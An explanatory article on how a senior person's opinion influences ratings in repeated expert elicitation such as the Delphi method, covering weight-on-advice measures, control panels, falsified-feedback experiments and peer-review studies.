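# How an authority figure's stated opinion shifts group members' ratings in repeated expert elicitation

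## What is repeated expert elicitation, and how is a senior person's influence on it measured?

Repeated expert elicitation collects judgements from a panel of specialists by asking them the same questions more than once. Each complete set of answers is a round. Between rounds, the organisers show members a summary of the panel's answers, and members may then change their own. When data are thin or contradictory, organisations use it to forecast technologies, write clinical guidelines, or choose the outcomes a drug trial should track. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, in which members answer anonymously. Air Force researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, devised the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Medicine has been its biggest user since the 1980s, according to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi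 Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023).

A senior person here means anyone with higher rank, formal power or recognised standing relative to the panel members, such as a boss, former teacher or famous colleague, whether or not that person sits on the panel. If members learn a senior person's opinion before they finish rating, some may show deference, which means moving their ratings toward that opinion because of who holds it. The most direct test would be to send a named superior's opinion to an expert panel between rounds, but no published experiment appears to have done this. The evidence comes from related cases: panels that received falsified feedback, peer reviewers, hiring panels, drug advisory committees, and groups whose leader spoke early or late. Some of these are much closer to the situation than others.

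### One proposal, nine raters

In a hypothetical panel, nine people each rate whether a research proposal deserves funding, using whole numbers from 1 (certainly not) to 9 (certainly). Medical panels often use the same scale to rate whether a treatment suits a particular kind of patient.

In the first round, the nine ratings are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The organisers calculate the median, or middle rating, which is 5, and the spread, or how far apart the ratings lie. One measure of spread is the interquartile range, the interval that holds the middle half of the ratings, here 3 to 7. Another is the standard deviation, here 2.1 points, which is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the mean.

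Each member then receives the median and interquartile range as feedback, perhaps with a reminder of their own first rating and a few unsigned reasons from colleagues. In the second round the same nine people, in the same order, answer 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 8. The median is still 5, but the interquartile range has narrowed to 4 to 6 and the standard deviation has fallen to 1.5. The organisers can stop here or run more rounds. Members don't have to agree. The organisers take the final median as the panel's judgement and treat the remaining spread as part of the result.

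Real exercises vary a good deal around this pattern. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 health studies and identified as essential several people with specialised knowledge, at least two chances to answer, and feedback in between. In 43% of the studies, the organisers said they had modified the method. Modification can mean fixing the number of rounds in advance or bringing the members together in a room. Meeting in person matters a great deal when a senior person is involved.

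*Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) describes a RAND panel that estimated the year in which a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The first answers ran as late as 2100. Members then saw the median and interquartile range, and anyone whose new answer fell outside that range had to give a reason. The organisers circulated a summary of the reasons, then the criticisms of those reasons, and after the fourth round the median was 1990 with an interquartile range of 1985 to 2000. Helmer noticed that having to justify an extreme answer led members without strong convictions to drift toward the median, while those who thought they had a good argument kept their answers and defended them. Panel members are therefore under some pressure to change their answers even when no senior person is involved.

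### Anonymity and the ways round it

The method grew out of dissatisfaction with committees. RAND had already worked on the statistics of pooling individual opinions when Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds with controlled feedback in 1953. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) was the first published account, and it gave the aim as the most reliable consensus obtainable from a group of experts. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) cited studies of face-to-face groups in which the most talkative member largely shaped the group's opinion, and success in influencing the group had no significant correlation with competence on the problem. Dalkey's remedy was to use anonymity to limit the influence of dominant individuals, controlled feedback to cut out irrelevant talk, and a median to remove the need to push everyone into agreement.

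Helmer objected early on to round-table discussion, partly because of "specious persuasion by the member with the greatest supposed authority". *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) lists the difficulty of publicly contradicting people in higher positions among the standard problems of committees. Turoff, who wrote that chapter, doubted that this would do much harm in a committee of about ten with enough time and a guarantee of privacy.

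Anonymous questionnaires hide who gave which rating, but group members can still learn a senior person's opinion in at least four other ways.

The simplest way for a senior person to share an opinion with the group is to send a message. Between rounds, for example, the head of the funding agency writes to all nine members that the proposal looks like an 8. This is convenient for researchers because the opinion is a number and everyone receives it at a known time.

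A chair's influence is harder to measure when the chair gives an opinion in words rather than as a number. Khodyakov and colleagues note that health researchers have added discussion meetings to many Delphi exercises. If a chair at such a meeting calls a proposal "obviously strong" before the second round, someone has to decide afterwards whether that meant a 7 or a 9, and the measured influence depends on that decision.

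The feedback can also carry a senior person's opinion. Written reasons normally circulate without names, but organisers may leave a signature on a comment, or experts in a small field may recognise the author from the argument. Organisers can also add their own material. Turoff allowed the design team to add comments to the summaries when a panel was neglecting an issue, provided it did so sparingly and did not try to sway the result. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) added one relevant fact to the usual median and quartiles, and respondents changed more of their answers and became more accurate. They added a fact rather than an opinion, with no superior's name on it, so the experiment shows that added material can change answers but does not test the effect of rank.

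Last, everybody may know the senior person's preference before the exercise starts, for example because the director has championed the proposal for years. There is then no message or remark to record during the exercise, and the first ratings already reflect whatever influence the director has. If members shade their first ratings upward and then leave them unchanged, comparing the first and second rounds will not reveal this influence. Detecting it requires comparing first-round ratings with those of similar experts who do not know what the director wants.

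### Weight on advice

Suppose the agency head's message has arrived, and a member who first rated the proposal 4 now knows that the head would give it 8. The member can move toward 8, ignore the message, or move away from it. A single number covers all of these responses. Psychologists took it from experiments in which a person makes an estimate, receives somebody else's, and then makes a final estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, trace it to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997, and Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, used it to pool 129 separate sets of data. In the terms used here:

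weight on advice = (second rating − first rating) ÷ (supplied opinion − first rating)

The weight is how far the member moved toward the senior person's opinion, divided by the distance between that opinion and the member's first rating. If the member moves from 4 to 6 and the senior person's opinion is 8, the weight is (6 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4) = 0.5, because the member has moved half the distance. A member who stays at 4 has a weight of 0, one who moves to 8 has a weight of 1, and one who goes past 8 has a weight above 1. A member who drops to 3 has a weight of −0.25. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a paper on how pathologists respond to a computer's estimates, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) interpret negative values as a sign of distrust, for instance because the recipient suspects the source is biased.

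The weight is undefined for a member who already agrees with the senior person. If the first rating and the senior opinion are both 8, the bottom of the fraction is zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the measure is also unreliable when the two are close. On a nine-point scale, a member who starts at 7 and shifts by one point, perhaps only because of a change of mood, scores either 1 or −1. A member who starts at 2 and shifts by one point scores about 0.17 or −0.17. Averages of these scores therefore depend heavily on the members who had the least room to be influenced.

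A common fix is to clip the values, counting everything below 0 as 0 and everything above 1 as 1. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this can distort the average. Clipping has a worse defect for the study of senior people, because it counts members who moved away from the opinion as having ignored it. An alternative formula divides the size of the member's move by the sum of that move and the distance still remaining to the opinion. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the move. The member who fell from 4 to 3 in protest gets 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 0.17, which suggests a small move toward the opinion. It is safer to report the shift in rating points alongside the weight. Schultze and colleagues did so across six experiments, and the two measures showed different patterns. People moved more points the farther away the advice was, but they covered a smaller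 share of the distance when the advice was very near or very far than when it was in between.

They also found that people can respond to advice even when its measured weight is zero. People who received advice close to their own estimate often kept that estimate and became more confident in it. A panel member who gives a 7, hears that the agency head says 8, and then keeps the 7 with more confidence has responded to the message, but only a question about confidence would reveal this.

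The weight also does not show why someone changed their rating. Most later work relies on a distinction that the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew in 1955, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence occurs when someone changes a rating because they take another person's opinion as evidence about the right answer. Normative influence occurs when they change it because they want approval or want to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. Deutsch and Gerard thought the two commonly occur together, and that people can say things they do not believe in order to match what others believe.

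The meaning of a weight of 0.5 depends on which of these influences moved the member. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows how to interpret the weight if the influence was purely informational. A member who averages two opinions according to how precise each seems gives the other opinion a weight of *w* when its perceived precision is *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) times that of the member's own. A weight of 0.5 then means that the member regards the agency head's judgment as exactly as reliable as their own. If the member moved to keep the agency head happy, the weight does not measure perceived reliability. Weights below 0 or above 1 cannot be interpreted this way in either case.

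### Why there has to be a control panel

So far we have attributed the whole move from 4 to 6 to the agency head, which almost certainly overstates the agency head's influence. People also change their ratings between rounds for reasons unrelated to senior people, and a before-and-after comparison within one panel does not separate those reasons from the agency head's influence.

Dalkey's 1967 paper gives the clearest evidence that answers can converge without feedback. A group of 23 people answered twenty almanac-style questions, saw feedback, and answered again. Another 11 people were asked to reassess the same questions without feedback or a reminder of their first answers. Except on two questions, the 11 converged about as much as the 23, and their second answers were as accurate. Dalkey concluded that "rethinking" was a major factor. Feedback did have some effect. Among the 23, the second-round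 interquartile range lay inside the first-round range on every question, compared with thirteen of the twenty questions among the 11. But without the group of 11 for comparison, feedback would have seemed responsible for changes that mostly happened without it. The groups were small and answered trivia, so the exact balance between rethinking and feedback may not carry over to experts.

The feedback itself also influences ratings. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reports experiments, mostly with UCLA students, in which the chance that a person would change an answer rose almost linearly with its distance from the median, until that distance became large. In the invented panel, a member who gave a 4 and sees a median of 5 already has a reason to raise the rating. The agency head's 8 could move the member in the same direction, so one panel alone cannot separate the agency head's influence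 from the median's.

A control panel corrects for this. It is a comparable panel that rates the same proposal and goes through the same steps but receives no message. Suppose members of the control panel who began at 4 rise by 0.5 on average. The message then accounts for 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points of the original member's move, and the weight falls from 0.5 to 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375. Nobody can know what a particular member would have done without the message, so the 2-point move should also be an average, taken over members who began at 4 and received the message.

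Without that correction, the formula can overstate or understate the senior person's influence. The nine-person panel described earlier did not hear from a senior person. If we apply the formula anyway, with an imaginary senior opinion of 8, the three lowest raters seem to have deferred to it because they rose toward the median, and the three who began at 6 and 7 seem to have resisted it because they came down toward the median. The average weight, excluding the member who started at 8, is −0.24, which a careless analyst would report as a backlash against the senior person's opinion.

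The control panel needs the same proposal and the same kind of feedback sheet as the other panel, because feedback can affect how members revise their ratings. Schifano and Niederberger cite one experiment in which experts revised less often when they could see their own previous rating, and another in which members were more likely to converge on the group's view if the feedback reported agreement above 75%. The organiser should choose at random who gets the message. If members answer privately, the organiser can randomise individual members within a single large panel. If they meet and talk, the message will spread, so the organiser has to randomise whole panels, which takes many more people.

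The difference between the panels in round two is the direct effect of the message. When the message raises some ratings in that round, it also raises the median that everyone sees before round three, which influences even members who ignored the message. The difference in round three therefore includes this indirect effect too.

The agency head's 8 might move people simply because it is an extra opinion, whoever gives it. To isolate the effect of rank, a third panel should receive the same 8 from an unnamed colleague. Suppose its members raise their ratings by 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 with no message and 2 with the agency head's name attached. The opinion alone then accounts for 0.7 points and the name for another 0.8, which correspond to weights of 0.175 for the opinion and 0.2 for seniority. Few studies in this field have all three panels, and researchers who compare only the no-message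 and named panels can easily mistake ordinary advice-taking for deference.

### Mean and spread

The remaining mistake is to average everything into one figure. The table repeats the nine first-round ratings with some possible second rounds. The members are in the same order throughout, and all the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Average weight on an opinion of 8 |
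|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.0 | 2.1 | – |
| Second round, no senior opinion | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 1.5 | – |
| Second round, most lean toward the 8 | 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Second round, the panel splits over the 8 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.27 |

In the last row the message has had a violent effect. Seven of the nine members changed their ratings, the sceptics to spite the agency head and the sympathisers to fall in line. Yet the mean is exactly where it started, and so is the median. An organiser who reported only the centre of the ratings would conclude that the panel had shrugged the message off. The standard deviation, up from 2.1 to 3.0, gives the split away. This is polarisation in the sense used here, ratings moving apart into opposed groups. (Psychologists also use "group polarisation"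 for a whole group becoming more extreme in a single direction, which is a different thing.)

The average weight also obscures the difference between the two panels. It is 0.27 in the panel that split and 0.33 in the panel that mostly went along, both close to the mean of about 0.3 that experiments on advice typically report. Soll and Larrick pointed out that a mean weight of this size suggests that everyone compromises a little, when individuals may be doing quite different things, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* takes up their point. Clipping, which sets negative weights to zero, makes the average more misleading. It raises the divided panel's average to 0.38, which makes that panel look like the more deferential of the two.

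Spread alone is just as misleading. It fell in the panel that received no senior opinion, and it fell further in the panel that leaned toward the 8. Panels normally converge. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that this happens mainly between the first and second rounds, which is also when a senior person's message would be likely to arrive. A narrower spread also doesn't guarantee better answers. In the experiments Dalkey reported in 1969, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, but the answers converged more than that improvement justified. For a given amount of disagreement, the panel's error was larger in the second round than in the first.

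Some panels split even without a senior person's influence. Helmer saw a few in which opinions gathered around two separate values, and suspected that the members were using different data or interpreting the same data differently. A split after a senior person's message therefore needs to be compared with a control panel, just as a shift in the mean does.

It also helps to know who ended up on which side. Turoff recommended keeping track of subgroups within the panel, and Linstone and Turoff's handbook describes a simple index that adds up the absolute differences between the average ratings of every pair of subgroups. If junior, mid-career and senior members average 7, 6 and 3 on a proposal, the index is 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. The index means little by itself, but an organiser can use it to rank items by how sharply the subgroups disagree. If it jumps on the one item that the agency head commented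 on and stays flat on the rest, the organiser has reason to check that item for the head's influence.

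## How far do experts change their ratings when the opinion they are shown carries no rank?

In the hypothetical panel, seeing an 8 from an unnamed colleague raised ratings by 0.7 points compared with seeing no message, and attributing the 8 to the agency head added another 0.8. Real experiments can estimate something like the 0.7-point effect. Researchers have shown panels the ratings of anonymous strangers, sometimes genuine and sometimes made up, and recorded who changed their answers and by how much. Only the part of a shift beyond what anonymous ratings produce can be attributed to seniority.

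### Revision when the feedback is honest

In experiments Dalkey reported in 1969, students estimated quantities they were unlikely to know but could reason about, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. Answers to a single question often differed by a factor of ten thousand. Dalkey therefore compared them on a logarithmic scale, where an answer ten times too high is as far off as one ten times too low.

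The students saw the median and the upper and lower quartiles, then answered again. Those whose answers were further from the median changed them more often and by more. Beyond about twice the distance from the median to the nearer quartile, the frequency of changes became erratic, partly because few answers were that far out. A surprising number of students moved straight to the nearest quartile instead of part of the way toward the median. They may have wanted to be within the normal range without caring much where.

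Among students equally far from the median, those whose answers were further from the truth changed them more, although nobody had told them the right answer. Dalkey compared the two effects to physical forces, a strong "pull of the median" and a much weaker "pull of the true", but he could not explain from the data how the second one worked. Perhaps people with little relevant knowledge often realize this, and change their answers more readily than people who have reasoned their way to one.

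Dalkey's figures on who kept their first answers fit that guess. These "holdouts" tended to be closer to the truth than the "swingers", who changed theirs. This difference is enough to improve the group's average even if the swingers are merely following the crowd. Suppose the right answer is 100, five holdouts average 110 and five swingers average 170, so that the whole group averages 140. If the swingers move halfway to the group's average, their own average falls to 155 and the group's to 132.5, though none of them has learned anything about the question. Dalkey noted that this mechanism could not explain all of the improvement, because the whole group was more accurate than the holdouts in 125 cases after the second round, up from 94 after the first. When a group's first answer was already close to the truth, however, its second was on average further away.

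The students who guessed about African telephones were far from specialists. A short study by Mulgrave and Ducanis in Linstone and Turoff's handbook came a little closer to testing experts. Its 98 participants were graduate students of education, most of them schoolteachers, and some of the questions concerned class sizes and teachers' salaries. In the second round, participants changed between half and about three-quarters of the answers that lay outside the interquartile range, depending on the kind of question and the kind of person. They changed fewer than three in ten of the answers inside it. By the third round, they changed fewer than three in ten both inside and outside the range.

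Mulgrave and Ducanis also gave the class a personality questionnaire and compared the most dogmatic 27% with the least dogmatic 27%. They expected the dogmatic group to change fewer answers, but it changed answers significantly more often in both the second and third rounds. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that dogmatic people look to an authority for support and treated the group's median as one because they had no other. If they are right, even members of an anonymous panel show some deference, to the majority rather than to a boss. In the second round, the dogmatic group changed fewer answers on subjects they knew about than on subjects they did not, but this difference had disappeared by the third.

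Experts sometimes change their ratings for no obvious reason. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, also writing in the handbook, ran four rounds of ratings with a class of transport planners. About 15% of the people whose rating already matched the most common one changed it by the next round. At that rate, one or two of nine people who all agreed would change their ratings without any pressure to do so. The researchers treated this as background noise and considered opinion settled when the distribution changed by less than 15%.

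Participants in three other Delphi surveys gave 2,298 reasons for changing their ratings. "Time to reflect" made up 23% of the reasons, and vicarious thinking, which means considering the question from other people's position, made up another 21%. These explanations are weak evidence about influence, since few people like to admit that they followed the crowd. But the "time to reflect" responses agree with Dalkey's earlier finding about rethinking.

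### What the feedback contains

Dalkey suspected that the median caused too much convergence by giving people an obvious target. One possible remedy was to tell each person only their own percentile, for example that their estimate was higher than 80% of the others, so that they had a reason to reconsider but no number to copy. Dalkey and colleagues tried this the following year, and the answers were no more accurate than when people saw the median and quartiles.

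Circulating people's reasons did not help either. In another of the 1969 experiments, Dalkey asked students whose second answers fell outside the first-round interquartile range to explain their answers, then gave everyone in their group a summary of the reasons before the third round. Students in a control group received only the statistics and wrote no reasons until the third round. The group that saw reasons was no more accurate and improved no faster. In an earlier trial with reasons but no control group, answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse.

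A senior person who sends a panel a rating will often attach an argument, and these results are not enough to conclude that the argument adds nothing. Students have few good arguments about how many telephones there were in Africa, whereas a clinician may cite a trial that other members have not read. Dalkey also measured whether reasons made answers more accurate, not whether they led people to change their answers.

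### False feedback

When experts move toward their panel's real median, it is hard to tell whether seeing it influenced them. The median summarises what the panel knows, so they may be following each other or separately reaching the same answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing invented feedback instead. Panel members have no independent reason to move toward a made-up number, so any movement toward it beyond what occurs in a control panel must come from having seen it.

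Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer asked 21 transport planners to rate nine goals for an imaginary transport link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the organisers drew accurate charts of the ratings for eight of the goals. For the ninth, minimising operating and construction costs, they drew a false chart that put the average well below the true one. They chose this goal because the participants had largely agreed about it and would be surprised to see a very different average.

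After seeing the false chart, enough participants lowered their ratings of the cost goal to change the distribution noticeably. The researchers measured change by counting how many people would have to switch ratings to turn one round's distribution into the next. For the cost goal, this was 38% of the class, or eight people, the largest change among the nine goals. The other eight goals averaged about 17%. They serve as a rough control because the same people rated them in the same session with accurate feedback. By that comparison, the false chart accounts for the movement of four or five people out of 21.

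Most of the effect disappeared in the next round, when the participants saw the true second-round ratings. Their own ratings went back to roughly where they had begun, with a slight downward shift that lasted to the end. The average was 6.14 in the first round and 5.86 in the fourth. Scheibe and colleagues called this a residual effect of the manipulation, but a drop of 0.28 points among 21 people is small enough to have happened without the manipulation.

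A larger and better-controlled experiment in 1977 put two groups of thirty United States Air Force officers, all studying for a business degree, through a Delphi exercise with thirty factual statements. The first group received false statistics on fifteen of the statements and the second group received them on the other fifteen, so for each statement one group saw real figures and the other saw false ones. The organisers largely succeeded in moving the groups to the numbers they had picked, and running more rounds increased the effect. The same thing happened when other officers answered questions about values, which have no correct answer.

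In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, a task on which they had good reason to trust their own judgment. They then saw a false group answer. Most moved their estimates toward it, and here too the effect grew over the rounds. Tolon concluded that knowing the subject is not enough to make someone a good Delphi panellist.

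The mathematicians believed the group answer came from people as competent as themselves. Moving toward such an answer is usually reasonable, because averaging several independent estimates tends to reduce error. Their mistake was to trust the organiser. Still, the experiment shows that a group answer can sway experts even on a task where they could check their own work.

Influence grew with repetition in the officers' and mathematicians' experiments but faded among the transport planners. This is most likely because the planners saw one false chart followed by accurate ones, and learned that their colleagues were closer to their own first opinion than they had thought. The effect of a senior person's message sent once, between the first and second rounds, might also fade if most members ignore it, but if most follow it, the shifted median can sustain the effect.

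Confidence also changed differently across the experiments. Officers who saw false statistics became less sure of their answers overall, while most of Tolon's participants became surer as the rounds went on. An organiser therefore can't rely on falling confidence to show that somebody has misled the panel.

Scheibe and colleagues also noticed that participants whose ratings ended up closest to the majority's were less satisfied with the exercise and said they had learned less from the feedback. The researchers suspected that anonymity had made it easy to give in "but only on paper", and that these people might return to their original views later. The evidence is thin, because they compared eleven questionnaire measures with several measures of movement in a class of 21, and that many comparisons will produce a few correlations by chance. Still, there is more reason to suspect agreement only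 on paper in a panel that has heard from its boss, and a final round of ratings would not reveal it.

### Invented scores in a real grant competition

The best evidence on specialists comes from medical research funding. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues worked with Harvard Medical School on a competition for proposals to solve health problems with computation. They recruited 277 faculty members from seven American medical schools, about three-quarters of them from Harvard, to review 47 proposals. Each proposal had about nine reviewers, and most reviewers assessed only one proposal.

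The reviewers worked online and did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. The next screen showed their score beside a range, such as 2–5, that the researchers had invented but presented as other reviewers' scores. The whole range was always above a score of 1 or 2 and always below a 7 or 8. For scores from 3 to 6, it was randomly set above or below. Reviewers could then change their score. The organisers used only the first scores to make the awards, so that the invented scores could not cost any applicant money.

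Thirty reviewers formed a control group. They saw only their own score again, with the same chance to change it. Some accounts of the experiment give 277 participants, the total recruited, and others give 247, the number who saw invented scores.

Reviewers who saw invented scores changed their own in 47% of reviews, while nobody in the control group changed a score. All but one of the changes went toward the invented scores, and 87% of the changes were by a single point.

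These figures allow a rough estimate of the baseline. Averaged over all 393 reviews, the one-, two- and three-point changes amount to a shift of about half a point. The middle of the invented range was on average 2.75 points from the reviewer's own score, which gives a weight on advice of about 0.19. That is well below the roughly 0.3 typical of laboratory experiments and, by coincidence, close to the 0.175 in the hypothetical panel. The reviewers divided in the usual way, with roughly half ignoring the other scores completely and the rest moving about 40% of the distance.

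That estimate is rough because it divides one average by another, whereas a proper calculation would find a weight for each person. Reviewers could also give only whole numbers, so someone who wanted to move by a third of a point had to move a full point or not at all. If most ranges were as wide as 2–5, the near edge was only about 1.25 points away on average, and a one-point change took the reviewer most of the way there. Some reviewers may have stopped at the near edge, as Dalkey's students stopped at the nearest quartile.

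Was 0.19 too little? Teplitskiy and colleagues set out what a reviewer should do who cares only about accuracy. Such a reviewer gives the other opinion a weight of

(A − C) ÷ (A + B − 2C)

where A is the variance of the reviewer's own errors, B is the variance of the other opinion's errors, and C is their covariance, which is high when both tend to make the same mistakes. Equal reliability again gives a weight of one half, whatever C is (unless the errors are identical). If the errors are unrelated, a weight of 0.19 makes sense only when the other opinion's errors have about four times the variance of one's own. The reviewers had no grounds for thinking that. They were looking at what seemed to be several colleagues who all disagreed with them in the same direction, and the researchers had chosen that format because earlier work suggested it would be persuasive. Specialists evidently overrate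 their own judgement much as students do. An unsigned opinion from just one colleague would probably have moved them less.

No ratings changed in the control group, which seems at odds with Dalkey's finding that people's answers converge when they reconsider without feedback. But Dalkey's group had no reminder of their first answers, whereas these reviewers had theirs in front of them. With only thirty reviews, the true rate of unprompted change could also have been as high as about 10%.

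Even one-point changes can decide who gets funded when the leading proposals have similar scores. Only two of six winning proposals would have kept their place if the organisers had used the revised scores. This overstates the effect of honest feedback, because the invented scores were unrelated to the proposals and anyone who had given a 7 or 8 could only see lower ones.

The reviewers were real specialists making a real assessment, and they could revise their ratings after seeing other opinions, much as they would in a Delphi exercise. Unlike a message from the agency head, however, the opinions they saw carried no rank. The other reviewers were anonymous and would never find out whether anyone had agreed with them, so there was little to gain by pleasing them. Almost all of the half-point shift is therefore likely to be informational influence, which makes it a good baseline for the studies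 in which the source has power.

### Which reviewers moved

Reviewers were told only the source's field. The screen attributed the invented scores either to scientists with research interests like the reviewer's own or to data science researchers. Teplitskiy and colleagues had reasons to expect an effect in either direction. People tend to favour their own group, but colleagues from the same field are more likely to share one's mistakes, which makes an outsider's opinion more useful. The label made no difference. Reviewers changed 48% of their scores when the invented scores were attributed to their own field and 46% when they were attributed to data science researchers. The two motives may have cancelled out, or the reviewers may not have paid attention to the label. Describing the source does not automatically change how far people move their ratings, so adding a job title might not either.

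The reviewer's first score mattered much more. Reviewers who had given a 7 or 8 lowered their score 64% of the time, but those who had given a 1 or 2 raised it only 24% of the time. The researchers thought reviewers might find it more embarrassing to have missed a flaw than to have been too strict. If so, committees will tend to favour safe proposals, because risky ones attract more extreme scores and reviewers lower high scores more often than they raise low ones.

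That explanation is uncertain because low scorers saw only higher scores and high scorers saw only lower ones, so the comparison mixes up reviewers' starting scores with the direction of the scores they saw. For starting scores from 3 to 6, where the direction was random, about half of reviewers moved toward the invented scores, whether those were higher or lower. This suggests that people who dislike a proposal are stubborn, rather than that praise is generally less persuasive than criticism. However, when Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues returned to the question with 369 evaluators, they found that evaluators lowered their scores by more points after seeing harsher ones than they raised them after seeing kinder ones.

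The direction of a senior person's opinion may therefore matter as much as their rank. An agency head who wants to sink a popular proposal has an advantage over one who wants to rescue an unpopular one. In the hypothetical panel, the agency head most needs to persuade the members who gave the proposal a 2 or 3, and reviewers with scores near the bottom of the scale were the hardest to shift. A researcher who compared a senior person's praise with an anonymous colleague's criticism could easily miss a real effect of rank.

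Women were about 13 percentage points more likely than men to change their scores, after allowing for career stage, citations and other differences. Men and women reported almost the same expertise and almost the same confidence in their first scores, and women's scores were just as close to those of the other reviewers. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of women among a proposal's reviewers, women were about 8 percentage points less likely to change their scores, while men's behaviour stayed the same. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggested that women in male-dominated fields imagined the anonymous reviewers to be more competent than themselves. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern and did not ask the reviewers. They also judged how male-dominated a field was from the nine or so people who reviewed each proposal, which is a crude measure.

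The last difference is in the seniority of the person receiving the opinion. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured standing by the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a scientist has *h* publications with at least *h* citations each. Reviewers in the top tenth, with an h-index above 68, changed their scores about 26 percentage points less often than reviewers in the bottom half. Those in between did not differ reliably from the bottom half. The size of the gap is uncertain because only about 29 people were in the top group and the researchers could not assign fame at random. There was no sign that the gap reflected better judgement, since a reviewer's h-index had almost no relation to how close their score was to everyone else's. However, that test would also count an eminent reviewer as wrong if they saw something the others had missed.

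A panel's ratings can therefore drift toward those of its most eminent members, even when no one knows who they are, because those members change their scores less often than others do. The drift in a single round is small. Suppose an eminent reviewer gives a proposal an 8, an ordinary one gives it a 4, and each sees the other's score unsigned. If the ordinary reviewer has a 50% chance of moving one point toward the other's score and the eminent one has a 24% chance, their expected scores become 4.5 and 7.76, and the average rises from 6 to 6.13.

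## How much does seniority add to an opinion's influence?

Showing reviewers' names and ranks should add to the slight influence that eminent reviewers have even when anonymous, but no published experiment appears to have directly tested by how much. There is therefore no measured effect to compare with the 0.8 points that the agency head's name added in the hypothetical panel. The closest studies mostly report whose view prevailed or who changed their mind, not how far anyone's rating moved toward a senior person's.

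### Showing and hiding reviewers' names

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest randomised test, which took place during peer review for the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Three or four reviewers read and scored each paper, then discussed it in writing online and could revise their scores. A meta-reviewer, similar to a journal's associate editor, joined the discussion. The researchers randomly divided the papers and the reviewers into two groups. Reviewers in one group could see the names of colleagues reviewing the same paper, and those in the other could not.

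The researchers counted professors and other professional researchers as senior, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as junior. Because papers received a final decision but no final score, they judged whose view had prevailed by treating the reviewer with the highest first score as closest to an acceptance and the reviewer with the lowest as closest to a rejection. If a senior reviewer gave a 7 and two juniors gave 4 and 5, the senior was closest if the paper was accepted, and the junior who gave the 4 was closest if it was rejected. They scored each paper 1 if only senior reviewers were closest to the decision, −1 if only juniors were, and 0 if both were.

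Each group had 242 papers with at least one reviewer of each rank. When reviewers could see names, the decision was closest to a senior reviewer's first score on 50% of papers and to a junior's on 25%, compared with 40% and 29% without names. The average score for seniors' advantage over juniors was 0.26 with names and 0.11 without (p = 0.04). The conference accepted 39% of these papers with names and 37% without, so the names affected whose view prevailed but did not make the conference noticeably stricter or more lenient.

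Senior reviewers wrote about 60% of the reviews, so their scores would often be closest even if rank had no influence. A rough calculation suggests that the average would then be between 0.05 and 0.1, and the result without names was not far from this. The group with names happened to have a slightly larger share of reviews by seniors, 63%, which could explain up to about a quarter of the rise.

Meta-reviewers could see everyone's name in both groups, so any tendency to side with professors would have affected both and would not explain the difference between them. The extra influence more likely came from what reviewers did once they knew who their colleagues were. Juniors commented about as often with names visible (0.57 comments per paper) as without (0.58). Seniors commented less when their names were visible, 0.40 comments per paper against 0.49, but still had more influence. In a survey,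 reviewers who had seen names reported feeling no less comfortable about disagreeing, although fewer than a quarter of those surveyed replied. Two respondents recalled renowned researchers using their stature to give their own reviews more weight.

The estimated rise of 0.15 is uncertain. Its plausible range runs from almost zero to about 0.3, and the p-value of 0.04 is weaker evidence because the trial made several comparisons. Discussion was also sparse, at about one comment for every two reviews, so a more active panel might show a larger effect. More importantly, the measure is based on final decisions, which don't distinguish a junior reviewer who gave in and raised a score from one who kept the score and lost the argument. These results therefore can't be used to calculate a weight on advice.

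### The same opinion from a different source

Showing names to a whole group changes several things at once. Senior members may argue differently, junior members may read the same comment more respectfully, and everyone may worry about their reputation. An experiment can avoid this by keeping the opinion fixed and changing only who holds it.

In *Who influences lower-status individuals more*, Frey, Flache and colleagues (2024) studied 592 white Americans aged 30 to 50 who had no more than a high-school diploma. Participants chose between two answers to questions on social and political topics. On the five key questions, they first saw the opposing answers of two earlier respondents, one with a similar education to theirs and one with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomised which respondent supported which answer, so that the appeal of the answers would cancel out.

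Participants followed the graduate more often than the person like themselves on questions of fact, such as how much the US National Park Service's budget had grown. The two had about equal influence on questions of opinion, such as whether that growth was a problem. Frey and colleagues had expected this. A degree suggests that someone knows the right answer, but it matters less when there is no right answer and people may prefer to side with their own group.

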